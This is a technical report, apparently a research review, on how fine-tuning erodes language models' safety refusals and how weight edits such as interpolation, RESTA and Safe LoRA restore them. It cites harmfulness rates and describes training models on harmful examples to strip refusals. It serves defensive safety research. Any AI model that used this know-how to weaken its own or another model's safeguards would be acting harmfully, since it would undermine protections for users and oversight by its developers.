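# Restoring safety after fine-tuning by correcting only selected layers or weight directions

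## How fine-tuning weakens safety and how weights can be edited afterwards

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at one task, such as solving school mathematics problems or answering questions about medical research. People usually start from a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning often weakens those refusals, even when nobody intends it and the examples contain nothing harmful. One remedy is to edit the model's weights (the matrices of numbers that determine its behaviour) after fine-tuning. Some methods edit the whole model. Others, of which Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE are the best known, edit only the parts that seem to have drifted away from safe behaviour, to try to keep more of the new skill.

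This report refers to four versions of a model. The **base model** has only been pretrained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Instruction and safety training turn it into the **aligned model**, which developers release under names like "chat" or "instruct". For example, Meta's Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is its aligned version. Training the aligned model further on a domain task produces the **fine-tuned model**. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* gives an example in which all three receive a request for bomb-making instructions. The base model rambles, the aligned model refuses, and the fine-tuned model starts giving the first step. Some repairs also need a **safety-tuned model**, a copy of the aligned model with extra training on safe answers to harmful requests.

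### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass over either Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested each model on 330 harmful prompts. The harmfulness rate, the share of answers that a judge marks unsafe, rose for Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and from 4.5% to 23.9%. Openly harmful data does far more damage (ten examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%), but a provider can at least try to screen it out. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety from harmless data worse, so careless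 training explains some of the loss, but not all of it, because the Llama-2 figures come from the officially recommended settings.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran a similar experiment on newer models and found a much larger effect. After full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 6.2% to 75.4% on the same kind of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand on about 10,000 refusals lowered Llama's starting rate to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples still raised it to 59.6%.

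Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the 100-example run, a somewhat larger loss of general ability than the "mild" one Guo and colleagues describe. Their results with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation and that most of the repairs are designed for, separate the safety problem more clearly from the loss of ability. With LoRA, Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, with MMLU still at 65.3%. Qwen2.5 reached 9.1% under the same treatment, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

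Fine-tuning on a narrow subject like arithmetic isn't reliably safer than fine-tuning on general instruction-following datasets like Alpaca and Dolly. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics, and the harmfulness rate on their own prompt set rose from 2.75% to 11%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same data substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful data did.

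It is less clear why this happens. One explanation is that a few examples happen to pull the weights in directions that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and the rate still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random 100. This suggests that conflict worsens the loss of safety, but that selecting for low conflict doesn't prevent it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* points instead to similarity. In its tests, 100 Alpaca examples from one tight cluster of list-writing tasks did more damage than the 100 that most resembled harmful data (56.3% against 40.7%). Models also lost more safety when their original safety training data resembled the later task.

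The damage is easy to reverse. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after a 100-example run, and that 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. The knowledge of what to refuse seems to survive while its connection to the output weakens, so a small edit to the weights might restore that connection. But such an edit would have to improve on a short round of extra training, which already takes little compute.

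### LoRA, and what counts as a layer

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a substitute for retraining every weight. The original matrix, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and their product is the update:

W_finetuned = W_aligned + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

The rank r is small, so the pair holds r(d + k) numbers where the full matrix holds dk. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as its example. For a square matrix that gives 65,536 trainable numbers against 16,777,216, or one in 256. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly where the aligned model left off. (LoRA also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling constant, which counts here as part of ΔW.)

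ΔW stays separate from the aligned weights until someone adds it in. This is useful here because anyone who has the two thin matrices can change the update for one weight matrix and leave the rest alone.

The word "layer" can mean a whole block of a model or a single weight matrix within it. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of blocks, each containing several weight matrices: query, key, value and output projections in its attention part, and more in its feed-forward part. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) both attach rank-8 updates to the query and value projections only, and call each adapted matrix a layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks and therefore 64 such layers; Qwen-2-7B has 28 blocks and 56 layers. Repairing 28 layers of Llama-2 changes 28 of 64 adapted matrices, a much smaller share than 28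 of 32 blocks. From here on, "module" means one adapted weight matrix.

### Cosine similarity, projection and singular values

Deciding whether a module has drifted requires comparing directions in weight space, which can be done with cosine similarity. For two matrices of the same shape, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two matrices' lengths. A matrix's length, or Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because of this division, doubling either matrix doesn't change the result, which is 1 if the matrices point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

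Orthogonal projection splits a vector into a part that lies within some chosen directions and a part perpendicular to them, then discards the perpendicular part. Suppose the update is (5, 0) and the only permitted direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The overlap is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the projection is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the discarded part is (3.2, −2.4). The projection shrinks the update from length 5 to length 3. The cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is also 3/5 = 0.6, because the cosine for a nonzero orthogonal projection equals the fraction of the length that remains. The projection also changes the second entry from 0 to 2.4, although fine-tuning had left that entry unchanged.

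With more than one permitted direction, put the directions into the columns of a matrix V. If they are independent, the projection matrix is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and PΔW projects every column of the update. Since ΔW = BA, it is enough to replace B with PB, and the result is still a LoRA update of the same rank or lower. In Safe LoRA, V is the alignment difference, meaning the aligned weights minus the base weights in that module. One consequence of the formula will matter later. If the columns of V already span the whole space, P is the identity matrix and the projection removes nothing. Projection only has bite when V leaves some directions out.

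Singular value decomposition is the standard way of getting from a big matrix down to a few directions. It writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ₁u₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂q₂ᵀ + …

where the σ's are positive numbers in decreasing order, the u's are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so do the q's. Keeping the first k pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight pieces. An alignment difference may have thousands, and a method can take the first few u's as its safety subspace, a set of weight directions that supposedly carries safe behaviour. The arithmetic guarantees that these are the largest directions of change. It doesn't guarantee that they have much to do with safety, because the same training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

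### One formula for the repairs

Nearly all the repairs fit a single template, applied module by module:

W_repaired = W_aligned + f(ΔW) + S

Here f(ΔW) is the domain update after some modification, and S is an optional safe update from another model. Two parameters recur. The mixing weight α is the share of the fine-tuned weights that a merge keeps. The threshold τ is a cut-off on each module's drift score, and modules that score below it are corrected. The drift score is the cosine similarity between a module's update and the same update multiplied by a matrix built from the alignment difference.

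- **Whole-model interpolation:** f(ΔW) = αΔW in every module. S is zero if the safer partner is the aligned model, and (1 − α)ΔW_s if it is a safety-tuned model with its own update ΔW_s.
- **Projection:** f(ΔW) is the projected update in modules below the threshold and plain ΔW elsewhere, with S = 0.
- **Selective merging:** αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_s in modules below the threshold, and plain ΔW elsewhere.
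- **Low-rank addition:** f(ΔW) = ΔW, and S is a low-rank matrix of safe directions.

Interpolating with the aligned model turns out to be a very blunt edit once one writes it out:

α(W_aligned + ΔW) + (1 − α)W_aligned = W_aligned + αΔW

Setting α = 0.8 shrinks every update in every module to 80% of its size without changing its direction. The drift scores stay the same, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on size. Whatever part of ΔW supports arithmetic shrinks by the same factor as whatever part weakened refusals.

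Shrinking the whole update uniformly can still work, because a network's behaviour does not scale in proportion to its weights. If refusals mostly return when the update is scaled to 80%, and arithmetic performance mostly holds, uniform shrinking is a good repair. Selective methods instead assume that the damage sits in particular modules or directions, and that these can be identified from the weights alone. Interpolating with a safety-tuned model also shrinks the domain update uniformly, but it adds a component of ΔW_s, which can point in a different direction from the domain update.

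### Tests and judges

Studies repeatedly use the same five tests to check whether these methods work, two for domain skill and three for safety.

| Test | Content | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | about 1,000 |
| PubMedQA | Yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research | 500 |
| DirectHarm4 | Direct harmful requests in four categories | 400 |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories | 330 |
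| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests (the "harmful behaviors" part) | 520 |

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 7,500 set aside for training. The usual score is the share of final answers that exactly match the reference. Current small models already do fairly well on GSM8K, which limits its use for measuring how much of the gain from fine-tuning a repair removes. In the SafeMERGE experiments, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 73.8% to 78.2%, so a repair that erased everything the model had learned from it would lower the score by about four points. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gained 22 points, so a bad repair would be easier to detect in that model.

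*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes research article titles that end in a question mark and asks for the answer, given the abstract without its conclusion. A model that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%, and a single human annotator scored 78%. In Djuhera and colleagues' results, Llama-2-7B-Chat also scores 55.2% before any fine-tuning, perhaps because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. Whatever the reason, a score of 55% demonstrates no skill on this test, so the scores of repaired models should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero.

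Qi and colleagues wrote the 330 prompts of the safety benchmark later named HEx-PHI to cover the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Lyu and colleagues made DirectHarm4 because AdvBench failed to detect some safety problems. After mathematics training, a Llama-2 model's rate of harmful responses rose from 2.75% to 11% on DirectHarm4, but only from 0.19% to 0.26% on AdvBench. Lyu and colleagues chose DirectHarm4's four categories because fine-tuned models tend to fail on them, so its rates are high by design.

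None of these sets is large. If the prompts are treated as a random sample, a harmfulness rate of 10% on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a score of 78% on 1,000 mathematics problems has one of about 1.3 points. A one-point difference between two repairs is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless it recurs across models.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the prompt, the answer and a rubric, asked for a score from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s towards the harmfulness rate. Lyu and colleagues did much the same. Hsu and colleagues also used a GPT-4 score, but they calculated their attack success rate with a keyword list, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. This measure is crude because it would also count gibberish from a badly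 damaged model, or a refusal in unusual words, as a success.

Djuhera and colleagues rely on a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify. They use Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B and cross-check it with Google's ShieldGemma-9B. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the model checks the prompt and the answer against a list of 14 hazard categories and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated. It must therefore label an answer safe or unsafe even if GPT-4 might have given it a 3. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* catalogue page, its English training data consists of answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3, which may or may not matter when it grades Qwen.

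All this makes rates from different papers hard to compare. Lyu and colleagues report a rise from 2.75% to 11% on DirectHarm4 after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, while Djuhera and colleagues report a rise from 5% to 27.8% with the same model, training dataset and test. The two papers used different judges, but they also differ in other ways. The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's question, matters at least as much as the judge. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the rate for the same model trained on the same mathematics data ranged from 11% to 57.5%, depending on the template used for both training and testing.

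## The case for correcting the whole model at once

The simplest repair, whole-model interpolation, moves every weight the same proportion of the way back towards the aligned model. It changes every module, including any that has lost safety but that Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE might skip because its drift score happens to be high. It also requires no theory of where in the network safety sits.

Correcting the whole model at once also requires only the aligned weights, the fine-tuned weights and one number, the mixing weight α. Safe LoRA needs the base model as well, which developers don't always release, and SafeMERGE needs a safety-tuned model and therefore some safety data. With LoRA, the whole-model correction just multiplies the update's scaling constant by α, so trying nine values takes nine evaluations and no extra training.

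### Merging with the model from before fine-tuning

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this idea directly. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on a domain task in the ordinary way.
2. Interpolate between the fine-tuned and aligned weights, with α at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
3. Keep the α whose merged model does best on held-out examples of the domain task.

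Safety plays no part in step 3. The reasoning is that people who deploy a model usually have validation data for their own task, but good safety data is scarce.

Farn and colleagues trained three models with rank-8 LoRA on four tasks, repeating each run with three random seeds. They tested reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, and coding on HumanEval, where the score is the share of programming problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts. For medical questions and API calls, they used BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference answer and has a maximum of 1. They used the guard model WildGuard to assess answers to harmful prompts. Each cell below gives the results for the aligned, fine-tuned and merged models, in that order.

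| Model | Task | Domain skill | Harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Reasoning (%) | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2 → 12.4 → 6.4 |
| | Medical | 0.524 → 0.571 → 0.574 | 1.2 → 38.9 → 4.1 |
| | Code (%) | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 1.2 → 11.7 → 4.3 |
| | API calls | 0.898 → 0.899 → 0.927 | 1.2 → 3.5 → 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reasoning (%) | 29.0 → 39.2 → 40.1 | 0.0 → 0.5 → 0.0 |
| | Medical | 0.515 → 0.525 → 0.524 | 0.0 → 1.9 → 1.2 |
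| | Code (%) | 52.0 → 52.6 → 53.0 | 0.0 → 5.8 → 3.0 |
| | API calls | 0.728 → 0.880 → 0.879 | 0.0 → 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning (%) | 24.2 → 65.9 → 67.0 | 9.1 → 17.9 → 12.3 |
| | Medical | 0.527 → 0.575 → 0.572 | 9.1 → 12.4 → 11.1 |
| | Code (%) | 85.9 → 88.1 → 89.4 | 9.1 → 8.0 → 7.9 |
| | API calls | 0.936 → 0.937 → 0.949 | 9.1 → 8.1 → 9.4 |

The merged model beat the fine-tuned one on domain skill in nine of the twelve cases and lost by at most 0.003 in the other three. It also had a lower harmfulness rate in ten cases. In the other two, API calls on Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning had done almost no damage to safety. That is a good result for such a crude method, but the recovery is uneven. Merging reversed about 92% of the rise in Llama's harmfulness rate after medical training but only 54% after reasoning training, where the rate remained about five times the aligned model's.

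Farn and colleagues also tried two more elaborate merging methods: SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, and DARE, which first deletes part of the update at random and enlarges the rest. Neither was better overall, and both were far worse on Llama's medical task, where SLERP gave 24.3% harmful answers and DARE 23.4%, compared with 4.1% for straight-line merging. This is surprising because the aligned and fine-tuned weights point in almost the same direction, so an arc and a straight line between them should give nearly the same result at any given α. The most likely explanation is that a larger α scored best on the validation data for SLERP and DARE, whose medical scores were slightly higher. If so, choosing α by domain skill alone can leave more than half the damage in place for a gain of 0.005 on a similarity score.

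Farn and colleagues compared merging only with two weak baselines, dropout and weight decay, which are standard guards against overfitting and don't target safety. Their results therefore don't show how merging compares with selective repairs such as SafeMERGE. Fine-tuning had also weakened Llama's ability to follow instructions, as measured by the IFEval benchmark, and merging restored most of it. There is no obvious reason why a repair aimed only at refusals would do the same.

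### Why a point between two models can work

Averaging the weights of two working networks usually produces a useless one if they started from different random weights, but it works much better if they share a starting point. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, the averaging method that Farn and colleagues later applied to safety, and found that accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the weights of an image model and those of its fine-tuned version.

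Language models often behave the same way. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) blended late training checkpoints with early ones. The blends kept the late checkpoint's accuracy on a single attempt and regained the early one's variety over many attempts. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) blended the direct-answer and step-by-step versions of Qwen3, a harder case because their weights lie far apart. Plain averaging still worked at 4 and 30 billion parameters, and some blends were more accurate and more concise than the step-by-step version.

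The usual explanation is that fine-tuning rarely leaves the region of low error, or "basin", in which it began. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents this as a theorem, based on 2020 work by Neyshabur and colleagues, and concludes that two models tuned from one checkpoint have no barrier of higher error between them. But the proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which is most of what it needed to show. And *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned on the same task often did have a barrier between them when they had learned different ways of generalising. This matters more when merging two separately trained models than when merging a model with its own starting point.

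For interpolation to be useful, refusals must also return early on the way to the aligned model, before much of the domain skill is lost. The best reason to expect this comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models. Refusals held steady up to a certain distance from the original weights and then collapsed abruptly, while performance on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually. The paper calls the flat region a "safety basin". It also found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples for five passes moved the model out of the basin, while adding 100 safe examples kept it inside.

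If a fine-tuned model sits just beyond the edge, keeping 80% or 90% of the update might restore nearly all its refusals for a small loss of skill. A model far beyond the edge would lose much more skill, because interpolation would have to remove more of the update. Random changes are only a rough guide to which case is typical, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

### What uniform shrinking costs

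Interpolation scales each update as a whole, so it can't improve the ratio of useful to harmful change within that update. It shrinks a module's entirely useful update by the same fraction as the most harmful one.

In the results above this cost is hard to see, because the last part of the update seems to have added little skill or even reduced it. It should appear when someone wants more safety than the skill-maximising α happens to provide. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, give an example from a related method, which averages the weights during training instead of afterwards. After each training step t, it updates a running average:

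θ_avg,t = ηθ_avg,t−1 + (1 − η)θ_t

On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, this cut the harmfulness rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 2.7% without any safety data. The score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, fell from 4.46 to 4.33. With Alpaca, the harmfulness rate fell from 18.5% to 3.1% and the MT-Bench score rose from 4.98 to 5.38. Raising η to 0.4 in the Dolly run eliminated harmful answers, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29.

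This is the strongest recent evidence for a correction that treats all weights alike, but it has limits. MT-Bench tests abilities that the aligned model already had, so keeping that score is easier than keeping a new domain skill. Choosing a better learning rate and batch size, without averaging, had already lowered the Dolly rate to 4.6%. The formula also doesn't obviously explain the result. With η at 0.25, the value in the successful Dolly run, the starting weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps, so they can hardly be keeping the model close to its starting point. A simpler experiment in the same paper tests interpolation more directly. Kim and colleagues mixed the original weights back into a finished model, at shares of up to one half, and harmful answers fell while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady.

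The results of merging also depend on which model is merged in. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruct models with their base models to make their confidence better match their accuracy, and scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, got worse as the base model's share grew. Averaging several models at once also shrinks each one's contribution. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model made by plain averaging of domain experts with a safety expert never refused more than 25% of harmful prompts. TIES, a method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts of sign before merging, reached 68.5%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the safety expert's update is concentrated in relatively few weights. If so, that is an argument for selective repair.

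### Adding safety back instead of shrinking the update

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, avoid the shrinking problem by keeping the domain update at full size and adding a safety vector to it. Their method, RESTA, is still uniform, since a single number scales the safety vector throughout the model. They treat the fine-tuning update as the intended change plus an unwanted step −λδ, where δ is a direction of greater safety. Adding γδ changes the unwanted step to −(λ − γ)δ, which is zero when γ equals λ.

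The hard part is finding δ. The obvious candidate is the alignment difference, but that also contains what the model learned about being helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead break the model on purpose and reverse the change:

1. Collect 100 harmful questions that an Alpaca-trained Llama-2 answered unsafely, together with helpful answers to them.
2. Train the aligned model on these, which gives a harmful model.
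3. Subtract: δ = W_aligned − W_harmful.
4. Add γδ to the fine-tuned model, with γ = 0.5.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and mathematics. One vector worked for all five LoRA models and another for the five fully fine-tuned ones, so the harmful training need not be repeated for each model. On CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, the average harmfulness rate fell from 33.6% to 13.2% with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% with full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the aligned model. The 100 training questions came from CatQA, so three outside test sets are a fairer check. On those, the average fell from 18.6% to 6.2% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.6% with full fine-tuning. The repair was weaker in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the LoRA models still gave harmful answers 27.4% of the time, down from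 53.6%.

RESTA has an optional extra step, DARE, which stands for "drop and rescale". Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, developed it to make models easier to merge. It sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p, so at p = 0.9 about nine entries in ten vanish and the rest grow tenfold. If an entry Δw multiplies an input x, its expected contribution afterwards is

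(1 − p) × Δw·x / (1 − p) = Δw·x

which is what it was before. The deletions do add random noise, with a variance of p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions. That factor is 0.43 at p = 0.3, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99, so high drop rates work only if the individual entries are very small. This fits what Yu and colleagues found. They could usually delete 90% of an ordinary fine-tuning update, and 99% in the largest models, with little loss of skill. The method failed after continued pretraining, which had pushed entries from about 0.002 to about 0.03.

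The same arithmetic suggests that DARE alone shouldn't restore safety, because it preserves the harmful part of an update as faithfully as the useful part. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) likewise concludes that the loss stays roughly the same after DARE, whatever the dataset. In the RESTA experiments, which used p = 0.3, DARE alone lowered the LoRA average on CatQA only from 33.6% to 31.5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues hoped that DARE would make the safety vector more effective. Adding DARE to the safety vector lowered the LoRA average slightly, from 13.2% to 12.2%, but made no consistent difference after full fine-tuning.

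Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA without DARE lowered domain performance by an average of 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. Those percentages are relative to the fine-tuned model's whole score, much of which the aligned model already had. The loss after LoRA is larger as a share of what training had added. Training on code raised the HumanEval score from 11.6% to 15.9%, and RESTA lowered it to 14.6%, removing 29% of the gain. It did not lower the GSM8K score. Across the five domains, RESTA removed about a fifth of what LoRA training had added, though this figure is rough, since the loss on code amounts to two problems out of 164. After full fine-tuning, it removed almost none of the gain, and the GSM8K score rose slightly, from 31.4% to 31.8%.

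## The case for projecting the updates of drifting layers

Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected the alignment difference V as a source of safe directions because it also contains whatever the model learned about being helpful. In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues still rely on V, but they use it to filter the domain update rather than adding it to the model. They assume that V marks safe directions, so they treat an update that fits poorly with it as suspect and try to keep only the part that fits. They hypothesize that this mismatch is the root cause of the safety lost in LoRA fine-tuning.

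The attraction over whole-model interpolation is that most modules keep their update at full size.

### How Safe LoRA works

The method applies four steps to every adapted module:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V.
2. Build a square matrix from V. The exact version is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the standard formula for a projection. The fast version is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm.
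3. Multiply the update ΔW by this matrix and compute the drift score.
4. If the score is below the threshold τ, replace the update with the multiplied one. Otherwise leave it alone.

Instead of setting τ, the user can choose a number K and correct the K modules with the lowest scores. The steps are the same after full fine-tuning, with ΔW as the difference between the fine-tuned and aligned weights.

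The edit needs only the weights of the base and aligned models, with no data or training. It is also quick. On an H100 GPU, Hsu and colleagues built one exact matrix in 2.17 seconds and one fast matrix in 0.0086 seconds. For the 64 modules of Llama-2-7B, that comes to about 140 seconds for the exact version and half a second for the fast one. Since the matrices are built only once per model, the time saved is little reason to prefer the fast version, and the choice should depend on what each matrix does to the update.

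Choosing τ is harder without data, because someone has to check the repaired model's safety and skill at each setting. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 in their main experiment. Djuhera and colleagues, who ran the official code as a baseline for SafeMERGE, tuned τ between 0.1 and 1.0.

### Experiments with harmful and mixed data

Hsu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 scored the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the harmfulness score is the average. In the harshest test, they fine-tuned on only 100 harmful examples, and Safe LoRA corrected every module. In a more realistic test, they mixed these examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. They measured the summaries with Rouge-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary, and general conversation with MT-Bench. Each cell gives the results for the aligned,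 fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

| Model | Training data | Skill | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | *MT-Bench (out of 10)* | |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful only | 6.31 → 4.54 → 6.34 | 1.058 → 4.66 → 1.055 |
| Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning | Harmful only | 6.31 → 4.33 → 6.40 | 1.058 → 4.71 → 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful only | 5.18 → 5.85 → 5.05 | 1.097 → 4.637 → 1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 6.31 → 5.06 → 5.62 | 1.058 → 2.25 → 1.09 |
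| | | *Rouge-1 (%)* | |
| Llama-2-7B | Dialogues and harmful | 34.00 → 50.66 → 49.79 | 1.058 → 2.63 → 1.297 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dialogues and harmful | 28.66 → 49.37 → 49.04 | 1.097 → 1.65 → 1.268 |
| Gemma | Dialogues and harmful | 32.38 → 49.95 → 46.49 | 1.033 → 3.803 → 2.209 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dialogues only | 34.00 → 49.57 → 50.96 | 1.058 → 1.27 → 1.061 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dialogues only | 28.66 → 49.04 → 47.64 | 1.097 → 1.16 → 1.15 |

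The mixed dialogue runs are the best evidence for the method, because they involve a skill that the aligned model lacked. On Llama-2, a threshold of 0.35 flagged only 7 of the 64 modules, about 11%. Correcting those 7 removed 85% of the rise in harmfulness and kept 95% of the gain in Rouge. Llama-3 needed corrections in about 35% of its modules, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to weaker alignment in the original model. Correcting them kept 98% of the Rouge gain but removed only 69% of the rise in harmfulness.

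Safe LoRA worked less well on Gemma, where it lost a fifth of the gain in Rouge and still left the harmfulness score at more than twice its original value. By the keyword measure, the attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 32.4%, a large improvement that still leaves the repaired model unsafe.

The comparison with other defences favours Safe LoRA less than it first appears to. One baseline, SafeInstr, adds safe answers to the training data, and these experiments used ten. On the mixed dialogues, SafeInstr did almost as well as Safe LoRA on Llama-2 (a harmfulness score of 1.32, with a slightly better Rouge score) and a little better on Llama-3 (1.236). Safe LoRA did clearly better on Alpaca, where SafeInstr's harmfulness score was 2.04. But Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so ten safe ones make up 0.02% of the data, while the published SafeInstr recipe uses about 3%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge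 that such methods need enough safe examples to work. They did not test whole-model interpolation, which, like Safe LoRA, needs no data.

They also raised the harmful share of the dialogue data on Llama-2:

| Harmful share | Modules corrected | Rouge-1 before → after (%) | Harmfulness score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 46.19 → 49.67 | 1.533 → 1.301 |
| 30% | 18 | 50.19 → 48.92 | 3.460 → 1.233 |
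| 50% | 34 | 48.24 → 49.71 | 3.915 → 1.312 |

Safety and summary quality both hold up well here, even with more than half the modules corrected. But the number of corrected modules rises with the amount of harmful data. The method adapts to this by itself if one fixed threshold produced all three counts. If Hsu and colleagues instead picked the counts by hand, a company would need to know how much of a customer's data was harmful before it could repair the model.

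The 10% row also shows how noisy these experiments are. Before repair, that model scored 1.533 for harmfulness and 46.19% for Rouge. The model in the main experiment, apparently trained the same way, scored 2.63 and 50.66%. That gap is larger than most differences between competing defences.

### What the two matrices do to an update

A projection removes nothing if the columns of V span the whole space, and in Safe LoRA they normally do. In Llama-2-7B, each query or value matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so V is square. If V also has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, it has an inverse, and

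V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

The difference between two checkpoints normally has full rank, because instruction and safety training adjusts all the weights and leaves at least a small change in every direction. The exact projection matrix is then the identity, so every drift score is 1 and the method never corrects anything, regardless of the update's direction.

The fast matrix isn't a projection at all. A projection multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0, and applying it a second time makes no further difference. Writing V in terms of its singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ gives

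C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ = Σ (σᵢ²/‖V‖) uᵢuᵢᵀ

so C multiplies the part of the update along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖. Directions in which alignment training moved the weights a long way get large multipliers, and the others get small ones.

If V = diag(2, 0.5), a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the exact matrix is diag(1, 1), which leaves every update unchanged. For the fast matrix, VVᵀ = diag(4, 0.25) and ‖V‖ = √4.25 ≈ 2.06, so C ≈ diag(1.94, 0.12). An update of (1, 1) becomes (1.94, 0.12), with a drift score of 0.75. An update of (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.12), which is 88% smaller but points the same way, so its drift score is 1. A low score from the fast matrix therefore means that C scales different parts of the update unequally, not that the update lies outside some set of safe directions. This difference matters for whether the score can locate damage.

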